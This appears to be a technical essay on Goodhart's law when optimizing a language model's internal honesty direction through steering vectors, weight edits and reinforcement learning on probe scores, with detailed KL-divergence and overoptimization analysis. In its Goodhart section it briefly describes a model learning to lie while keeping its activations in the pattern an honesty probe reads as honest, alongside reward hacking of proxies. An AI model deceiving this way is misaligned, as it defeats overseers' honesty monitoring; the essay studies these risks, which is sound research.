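# Goodhart Risk in Steering Vectors, Small Weight Edits and Reinforcement Learning on a Model's Internal Value Representation

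## A value direction inside a model and three ways to act on it

A large language model's internal state contains patterns that track properties people care about, such as whether the statement it is producing is honest. Researchers can turn such a pattern into a score and then try to raise the score in three ways. They can add a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, edit the model's parameters, or train the model with the score as a reward. But the score is only a proxy for honesty, and a proxy tends to stop tracking its target when someone optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. How much this affects the score depends a good deal on which method they use to raise it.

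### Activations, probes and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. At every token position it computes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. If the vector h enters a layer, then h + a + m leaves it (ignoring normalization), where a comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and m comes from a small feed-forward network. The view of this running total as a "residual stream" goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because layers add to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector in the same way, and every later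 layer will receive it.

The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in this space of activations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reviews it together with earlier work on truth and honesty. A direction is a vector v with as many entries as h. The dot product h·v (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) measures how far h points along v, and a higher value indicates more of the concept.

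Researchers find the direction by comparing a model's activations on contrasting examples. For honesty, *Representation Engineering* (2023) presented each of a set of true statements twice as a chat model's own words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after the same instruction with "a dishonest person". The statement is identical in both versions, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction.

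Two common methods turn such examples into a direction. The difference of means needs no training. It is the average activation of the honest examples minus the average activation of the dishonest ones. A linear probe uses a vector w to compute σ(h·w), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that the example is honest. Training adjusts w to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, describes both methods and uses the vector from each for both reading and steering. The two vectors can differ. The difference of means points from the centre of the dishonest activations to the centre of the honest ones, while training can tilt the probe's vector away from that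 line if this separates the two groups better. *Representation Engineering* mostly uses another method, principal component analysis, which takes the difference within each pair and finds the direction along which those differences vary most. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes choosing it by a majority rule over labelled examples.

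This gives a score for each token at each layer, so scoring a whole answer requires combining them. Wu and colleagues take the highest token score in the sequence. The lie detector in *Representation Engineering* sums the negated honesty scores of the middle 20 layers at each token.

*Representation Engineering* distinguishes honesty, asserting what one believes, from truthfulness, asserting only what is true. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore be honest but untruthful. The training labels record which character the model had to play, which measures neither property directly, so a direction built from them may partly encode role-play. The evidence on this point is mixed. The honesty vector classified held-out examples of the same kind with over 90% accuracy, and it also responded when a model lied because of an incentive, without being instructed to. But the detector also reacted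 to talk about lying. In one scenario, a student has to report a bad grade to the teacher. The model's answer gives the true grade, then remarks that it may be tempting to lie and "say that I did better", and the detector flagged that phrase even though the answer was honest.

There is also no single honesty direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) searched for directions that encode deception by repeatedly finding one and projecting it out of the activations. It found about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which trains a linear probe to spot unsupported claims, states that good detection doesn't establish that the direction is unique or that it causes anything. Showing causation requires stimulating the direction, suppressing it, or removing and then restoring it, and observing what the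 model does.

### Three interventions

Fixed steering is the simplest of the three methods. It uses a steering vector v, a layer, and a steering strength α. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv at that layer, usually at every token position, and the later layers use the shifted vector. The model's parameters don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. The vector is the same for every prompt, whether or not the model was about to lie, and the procedure doesn't adjust v or α in response to the honesty scores of the resulting answers.

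A weight edit makes the change in the model's parameters. It again uses a direction v and, in many versions, a second vector k that marks the kind of input on which the edit should act. The edit replaces a matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W + αvkᵀ. For an input x, the new matrix returns Wx + α(k·x)v, which adds the honesty direction to the old output in proportion to how closely x matches k. An edit can also delete a direction. Multiplying W by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes any component along v from its output, and *Representation Engineering* applies the same projection to activations. In both cases the difference between the new matrix and the old has rank one, so a single pair of vectors describes it completely. The experimenter computes the edit once from a formula and, as with steering, does not go back to the score afterwards.

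In reinforcement learning (RL) on the probe score, the model produces several answers to each prompt and the probe scores them. An update to the model's parameters then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. Practitioners often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original model's.

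In *Features as Rewards*, for example, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model for 360 steps to repair its own factual errors. When one probe flags a claim as a likely fabrication, the model must maintain, retract or correct it. Another probe estimates the probability that the retraction or correction resolves the error, and the reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, not from the model being trained, and this choice strongly affects what the training can exploit. The training targets factuality, but the same loop could use an honesty probe.

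The most important difference among these procedures is whether they use feedback. A one-shot intervention is a change computed once and applied without measuring the score again and adjusting, so the probe's errors enter only through the direction itself. Iterated optimization repeatedly produces outputs, scores them and changes the model towards higher scores. Any answer that the probe overrates therefore earns a reward, and the next round produces more like it.

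This distinction is less sharp in practice. Few people choose α without testing it. Wu and colleagues generate text at several strengths and have a language model rate it for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. They pick the strength that rates best on half of the instructions and test it on the other half. This is a round of feedback, but it compares only a handful of strengths and uses a judge's rating instead of the probe's. *Representation Engineering* also trains small low-rank matrices, for 40 to 80 steps, until the model's activations match the original ones shifted in the direction of honesty. This takes many steps, but the target is fixed in advance, and training stops pushing the activations once they reach it. RL on a probe score keeps pushing until the probe gives its highest possible score.

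### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines this more exactly. A system has possible states s, a true goal G(s) and a proxy M(s). The regulator, meaning whoever does the optimizing, cannot act on G and so acts on M, in the simplest case by keeping only states whose proxy value passes a threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse, and the paper distinguishes four mechanisms. Here, a state is an answer together with the activations behind it, G is the answer's honesty and M is its probe score.

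Regressional Goodhart arises because the score equals honesty plus noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both. Suppose that over ordinary answers honesty and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected honesty of only 2. The rest of its score comes from noise, such as a turn of phrase that happens to raise the probe's reading. Every imperfect proxy has this problem. Garrabrant pointed out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that it is the mildest of the four types, because the answer with the highest score still has the highest expected honesty, even though that expectation is lower than the score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, adds that a Bayesian estimate can correct the expectation in principle, but only if its prior can be trusted.

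Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Honest behaviour and a high score go together in the examples because the instruction to be honest produces both. Steering instead raises the score directly by adding αv to the activation h. The reading along v at that layer becomes (h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖², so it rises by α‖v‖² whatever the model then writes, even if v has nothing to do with honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing the grades. The answers become more honest only if later layers use v to determine what the model asserts. Garrabrant's post offers a test for causal Goodhart, which disappears if one selects naturally occurring answers with high scores instead of causing the high scores.

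The term is used more loosely in machine learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for high reward produces answers that are longer but no better. An honesty probe could similarly come to favour hedging. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, though, selecting among existing answers on such a feature is a regressional or extremal failure, because it involves no intervention.

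In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes activations outside the region where anyone has observed the relationship between score and honesty. A linear probe is trained on ordinary sentences, but its formula keeps returning higher scores for activations far outside their range. There the model may be producing repetitive or broken text that asserts nothing, and so is neither honest nor dishonest, even as the probe gives it a record score. This failure is hard to predict because very high scores are rare in ordinary text, so low honesty among them would barely lower the correlation that the probe's designers measured. Garrabrant's post recommends aiming for high but not extreme proxy values. Quantilizers, which sample at random from the top fraction of options, are based on the same idea.

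Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. A model that has some reason to deceive and is rewarded for its probe score might learn to lie while keeping its activations in the pattern that the probe classifies as honest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a closely related case, the cobra effect, named after a (possibly apocryphal) story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people in colonial India to breed them. In the cobra effect, a regulator adds a metric to an agent's own goal, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator had not considered. RL on a probe score has this structure if the model counts as an agent, and a minimal kind of agency may be enough. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody put an adversary there.

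Demski and Garrabrant write that, "roughly speaking", the four variants begin to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer no measurements to support this order, and causal Goodhart's second place looks doubtful for interventions on activations. Causal Goodhart depends on the route by which the score rises, and a steering vector takes the suspect route at any α above zero. The rest of the order is more plausible, because a procedure has to push hard or search widely before it reaches activations unlike any in the probe's training data or finds a way to evade the probe.

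## How to measure optimization pressure

Pushing hard on a probe score can mean moving the model's outputs far from what it would have written before, selecting strongly for high scores, or repeating many rounds of scoring outputs and adjusting the model. These can happen separately. A steering vector with a large α can make a model write text that it would almost never have produced, without anyone checking a score. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand answers selects strongly in a single round. People often treat the three as one quantity because reinforcement learning tends to do all of them at once.

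### KL divergence, per token and per output

KL divergence is the usual measure of movement. Let π₀(y) be the probability of an output y under the original model (the base distribution) and π(y) its probability after the intervention. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In other words, one draws an output from the changed model, computes the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and averages over many draws. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the order used here, the common one in training, gives a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability on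 outputs that the original found unlikely.

Nobody can sum over every possible output, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples. They generate text with the changed model, add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the tokens, and subtract the original model's total from the changed model's. This works equally well for a steered or edited model. A single sample can give a negative number even though the true divergence is never negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes a popular correction, which adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each term. The added quantity averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected result, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy.

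Papers report the divergence either per token or per output, and the two figures can differ by a factor of several hundred. As Tang and Munos explain, the KL divergence for a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions, over text that the changed model writes. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat for an answer of 100 tokens and 5 nats for one of 500. If a model only learns to write longer answers, its divergence per output rises, though its divergence per token may not.

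A per-token average also hides where the change happened. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions under one training method, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under a more restrictive one. (The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2.) Yet replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gains from training. Answers can therefore be quite different even when the average change per token is tiny. The whole-output figure is more useful for Goodhart effects, since honesty depends on what an answer asserts.

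### The price of selection

Selection is easiest to measure when it only discards answers. Suppose we sample from the original model and keep only the fraction q of answers with the highest probe scores. Each surviving answer becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/q). Keeping the top 10% gives ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. Each further halving of q adds one bit.

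Best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, is a softer kind of selection. To find its cost, replace each score by its percentile u among the original model's answers, as a number from 0 to 1. The percentile of a single answer is uniformly distributed, and the highest of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u], and E[ln u] is −1/n, so the cost is

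ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9. Best-of-10 gives 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for keeping the top tenth, because in 35% of cases (0.9 to the tenth power) none of the ten answers falls in the top tenth and a weaker one is chosen. These figures use the usual order of the two distributions. For the opposite order, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats for best-of-16.

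Many papers give ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, and one scores higher. Best-of-n can raise the better answer's probability from 1/2 to at most 1, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which holds if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. Paragraph-long answers usually meet this condition, but answers to yes-or-no questions, which are common in tests of honesty, don't.

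In both of these procedures, all of the divergence comes from selection, because answers with the same score keep their relative odds. Most interventions also change outputs in ways unrelated to the score. The KL divergence between the distributions of probe scores before and after the intervention isolates the part related to the score. The data-processing inequality guarantees that this number is no larger than the divergence between the outputs themselves. For a steered model, the probe has to read the finished text through the unsteered model, both for text generated before steering and for text generated with it. Otherwise the αv added to the activations would count as selection.

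Selection can compound over rounds of training. Suppose each round trains the model until it exactly reproduces the distribution of the better of two answers from the previous model. After two rounds, the model samples from the best-of-four distribution. After ten, it samples from the best of 1,024, at 5.9 nats, and after twenty, from the best of about a million, at 12.9 nats. Each round requires only a choice between two answers, whereas doing the twenty rounds' selection in a single step would take about a million samples for each prompt. Real training reproduces its targets less exactly, but the arithmetic shows how mild updates can reach outputs that nobody would find by sampling.

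### Exponential tilting

Discarding answers is a wasteful way to raise a score. The cheapest way, in KL divergence, is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each output x by a factor that grows with its score s(x):

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ·s(x)).

Here p is the base distribution, and ∝ means the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and a larger λ favours high scores more. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from p has a higher average score. The tilted distribution with λ = 1/β is also the theoretical optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where training maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence.

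For small λ, the KL divergence of p′ from the base distribution is about λ²·Var(s)/2, where Var(s) is the variance of the score under the base distribution. Substituting p′ into the definition of KL gives λ times the new average score, minus ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(λ·s) over the base distribution. If μ is the original average score, the new average is approximately μ + λ·Var(s) and ln Z is approximately λμ + λ²·Var(s)/2, which leaves λ²·Var(s)/2. The formula is exact for any λ if the scores are normally distributed. If a probe outputs a probability between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so tilting with λ = 1 produces a KL divergence of at most 1/8 nat.

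The score rises by λ·Var(s). Combining this with the formula for the KL divergence shows that the rise equals the standard deviation of the score times √(2·KL). Doubling the rise therefore quadruples the KL divergence, which is why researchers often plot results against the square root of the divergence.

Tilting is mostly a theoretical reference point, because sampling even one token from the tilted distribution would require a sum over every possible continuation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proposes a substitute, Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with a random n. When scores are uniformly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 nats more than tilting for the same average score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that ordinary best-of-n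 also comes close to tilting for bounded scores and large samples.

### A score made of value and error

The effect of selection on the property itself depends on the probe's errors. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, score = value + error. Suppose both parts are standard normal, so that the score has variance 2. On average, half of any score is value, so any procedure that selects on the score alone raises the average value by exactly half as much as it raises the average score.

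Tilting raises the score by 2λ and the value by λ, using λ² nats of optimization pressure. With 4 nats, the score rises by 4 and the value by 2. Tilting directly on the value, with no error, would raise it by 2.83 with the same 4 nats. The following comparison covers three procedures with nearly the same effect.

| Procedure | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|
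| Tilting with λ = 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Keeping the top 10% | 2.30 | 2.48 | 1.24 |

All three procedures use only the score, yet the divergence differs by almost half between the top and bottom rows, while the benefit is practically the same.

In this example the value never falls, however strong the selection, but that depends on the shape of the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme scores can consist almost entirely of error. An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that the same proportional rule holds approximately for small, bounded errors. If value rises and then falls in experiments, something other than well-behaved independent noise must be the cause.

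### The curves of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure overoptimization, the point at which a rising proxy starts to harm its target, but human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

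The gold score rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero for the original model, the following curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues relate a mostly to regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and b mostly to extremal Goodhart, which eventually makes the gold score fall. In the value-plus-error example, b = 0 and the curve is a straight line. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

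Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·exp(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently past its peak. Best-of-n loses its entire gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning loses its gain at e² ≈ 7.4 times.

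Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is a fairly demanding test. They chose the form for reinforcement learning more for convenience. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

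One sample question shows both the effect and the limits of the design. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy rated much higher and the gold model rated at −0.34. But the gold model gave 0.55 to the answer at n = 30,000, a definition of a pothole, which is more than it gave the sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy, and the experiment measures only the gap between two learned scores, so it cannot detect errors that both models share.

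### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in the gold score, both while the score was rising and while it was falling. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows roughly with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Lambert describes the same difference between the two methods from general experience.

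KL divergence counts every change in the outputs, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose training causes a model to open every answer with a phrase that the original model used once in a thousand answers. This change adds at least ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-2,700 sampling, even though the phrase may not affect the probe's score. A harmful change can also add very little divergence. If, on one prompt in a hundred, the model now always gives a false answer that it used to give one time in a thousand, this adds only about 0.07 nats to the divergence averaged over prompts.

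When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it peaked at a higher gold score. KL divergence is still useful for tracking one method as its strength increases, such as a single steering vector at several values of α. But if a steering vector and a reinforcement learning run are each 5 nats from the original model, that does not show that they have put the same optimization pressure on the probe.

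### Later tests of the curves

The models of 2022 were small by current standards, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with several different reward models as the proxy. Each problem has a known answer, so the decline cannot be an artefact of a learned gold model.

It is less clear that the curve must have this shape. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem says only that the curve for best-of-n, or for tilting, turns at most once. The true reward could therefore also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the good answers are those with scores between the 50th and 60th percentiles, together with those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer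 10.1% of the time for n = 1, 11.2% for n = 2, 1.5% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim does hold if the average true reward, as a function of the proxy score, turns at most once. That assumption is plausible for many proxies, but anyone who stops at the first peak relies on it.

The most substantial revision concerns the data behind the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped but could not fit a clean law to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the proxy's designers collect M comparisons between answers, and the optimized model stays within K nats of the original, the true reward can rise by at most

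σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, this is the same square-root law as for tilting. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence cannot raise the ceiling any further, and only more comparisons can. The logarithm makes them expensive: when M is large, multiplying it by ten adds just 2.3 nats of useful budget.

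Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M by varying M from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak score followed √(ln M) closely, with R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy trained on noise-free labels. ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(ln M) when they added noise to the labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because ln M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, though the tests did favour the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels. The data firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

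Two features of this work limit how far it applies to probes. First, its model treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a linear probe applies a single direction to all activations. Second, Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt. They never updated the language model against the proxy, so their results do not test the 2022 reinforcement learning curve.

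The number of rounds has a separate effect when the proxy changes between them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate what happens if designers train a new reward model after each of k equal stretches of reinforcement learning. If a and b stay the same and the distances of the stretches add up to d, the final gold score increases by b·d·ln k. This gain counteracts the term that bends the curve down but does not reduce the regressional loss. Each extra stretch also adds less than the one before, with an increase of 0.69·b·d from one stretch to two and 0.29·b·d from three to four.

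In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a process for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they collected new comparisons, retrained the proxy and optimized against it for 6,000 steps. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and for most variants the improvement slowed after the third round, which agrees in direction with the logarithm. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant.

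## Fixed steering vectors

A steering vector can substantially change a model's outputs without any selection. The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where it has an exact formula.

### Steering at the last layer

To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Token i receives the logit zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is its row and bᵢ a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to 1, so pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ). Replacing h with h + αv adds α(wᵢ·v) to the logit. With mᵢ as shorthand for wᵢ·v, the steered probabilities are

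p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(α·mᵢ).

This is exponential tilting, with mᵢ as the score and α as the parameter λ. The calculation leaves out the normalization that rescales h just before the multiplication by W. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds its vectors immediately before that multiplication, where the formula is exact.

An identity shows why tilting is optimal under a KL penalty. For α > 0 and any next-token distribution μ,

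E_μ[m] − (1/α)·KL(μ‖p) = (1/α)·ln Z − (1/α)·KL(μ‖p′),

where E_μ[m] is the average of m under μ, and Z is the sum of pᵢ·exp(α·mᵢ) over all tokens. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this identity to prove that the tilt is the only optimum. The first term on the right doesn't depend on μ, and the second is zero only when μ = p′. Steering at the last layer therefore produces exactly the next-token distribution that an optimizer would choose for the reward m with a penalty of 1/α, although nobody searched for it or evaluated a reward.

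The reward m, unlike a probe score, gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus that depends only on how well the token's row of W lines up with v. The word "yes" therefore gets the same bonus whether or not it is the true answer.

Steering also tilts one token at a time, without accounting for where each token leads. Suppose a model starts an answer with A or B, each with probability 1/2 and a bonus of zero. After A, the next token has m = 1 half the time and m = 0 otherwise, while after B it always has m = 0. Steering with α = 1 leaves the first choice at 50–50. Tilting whole answers by their total m would raise the probability of A to 0.65, because A's continuations have higher m on average. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) derives that, at the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the change in a token's probability likewise depends on how likely the answer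 is to succeed after that token. Entesari and colleagues note that steering generally cannot reproduce the reward-tilted distribution over whole answers, even with a separate vector at every position.

The form of the tilt is not evidence of optimization, because any change to a distribution is a tilt if the score is defined as the logarithm of the density ratio. The last layer is special because the score is known in advance, is the same in every context, and has an effect on the logits that is proportional to α.

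### What changes at a middle layer

Experimenters usually steer at a middle layer, where these properties no longer hold. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

LN(h + αv + R(α))·Wᵀ.

LN is the final normalization. The term αv remains in the residual stream through the last layer because every later layer adds to the stream, and R(α) contains any other changes that steering causes in those layers.

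Both LN and R(α) break the simple formula. Normalization divides by the size of the vector, so doubling α doesn't double the change in the logits. R(α) depends on the prompt, because the later attention and feed-forward blocks compute new outputs from the shifted activations. These blocks may amplify v, partly cancel it, or use it to raise the logits of tokens whose rows of W are unrelated to v.

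For small α, steering changes the logits by about α·J(h)v, where the Jacobian J(h) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at the steered layer. This is still approximately a tilt, but each token's bonus now depends on the context. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses J(h) and the second derivatives to analyse the KL divergence caused by steering at an inner layer. The second derivatives describe how the approximation fails as the steering gets stronger.

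This dependence on context makes the effect harder to predict, but an honesty vector needs that dependence to work. A fixed bonus for each word can only make a model sound more honest. To change what the model asserts, the later layers have to turn the same v into support for different tokens, depending on the question.

### A large divergence without selection

Suppose steering raises the logit of one token by 1 and leaves the others alone. If the token had a probability of 0.10, its new probability is

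0.10·e / (0.90 + 0.10·e) = 0.272 / 1.172 = 0.232.

The KL divergence is the new average bonus minus ln Z, or 0.232 − ln 1.172 ≈ 0.073 nats. The weak-tilt approximation, half the variance of the logit changes, gives only 0.045 nats because a logit change of 1 isn't small.

If 300 tokens in an answer behave this way, the whole answer diverges from the original model by about 22 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The token now appears about 70 times in the answer instead of 30. If the choices are independent, the original model would use it that often in fewer than one answer in three billion. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10 billion samples to reach the same divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets n to exp(mδ) for an answer of m tokens and an allowed divergence of δ nats per token, so the number of samples grows exponentially with length.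 A steering vector adds to the divergence at every token without drawing extra samples.

None of this requires selecting for the probe's errors. If the token is a filler word that the probe ignores, the distribution of probe scores doesn't change, despite the 22 nats. A vector that does raise the score still applies the same shift to every prompt, so it doesn't select the particular answers that the probe overrates. A larger α magnifies any errors in the vector itself, such as traces of role-play in an honesty direction, but cannot add new ones to it.

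Steering that has a small effect on each token can therefore have a large effect over a whole answer. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, excludes any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence at the last prompt token exceeds 0.1. The token in the example would pass this filter. At 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer would reach a total of 30 nats.

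Entesari and colleagues measured the total divergence in a 1.2-billion-parameter model by summing the divergence at each token over answers of up to 512 tokens written by the unsteered model. The total was 47 nats for their own method, 162 for the same optimization without its penalty, and 304 for an earlier method. They optimized these vectors against a reward, separately for each prompt, so selection did play a part, and the figures are useful mainly for their scale. They also show that a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. The penalized vectors were 28% shorter than the unpenalized ones but produced 71% less divergence.

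### How outputs change as α grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze the effect of steering strength in a simplified model. They divide the vocabulary into groups of tokens, one for each concept, and assume that every context contains tokens from a single group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from another group. The model stores a freely adjustable vector for each context, multiplies it by W, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector of the positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, minus the mean vector of the negative contexts, which don't.

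For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering then gives

p_α(z) ∝ p(z)·exp(α·M(z)).

This is the same tilt as before, but the bonus now measures how much more typical the token is of positive contexts. Under the paper's assumptions, M is positive for the target concept's tokens and negative for all others.

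The first theorem is that most tokens become more likely as α rises, peak, and then become less likely. This happens because the log-probability of a token z changes at a rate of M(z) minus the current average of M. The average rises with α, and once it passes M(z), the token becomes less likely. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which gain probability throughout, and those with the lowest M, which lose it throughout. The following invented example has two target tokens.

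| α | Token A (M = 2) | Token B (M = 1) | All other tokens (M = −1) | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

As α increases, token B's probability doubles and then falls below its starting value. The α at which it peaks depends on the prompt, so the same α can raise a token's probability on one prompt and lower it on another. If the model already strongly favours A, B's probability falls from the start. With an honesty vector, A could be an emphatic phrase such as "to be honest" and B the correct answer. Steering would then make the correct answer less likely on prompts where the model already strongly favoured such phrases.

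The second theorem concerns the concept as a whole, the last column of the table. Its probability increases with α along an S-shaped curve. The formula in the theorem allows a rescaling of α, and since any probability is a sigmoid of its own log-odds, the S-shape alone says little. The substantial result is that the target concept only ever gains. Other concepts whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M disappear at large α. (The paper's text says they return to their unsteered level, but its formula sends their probability to zero.)

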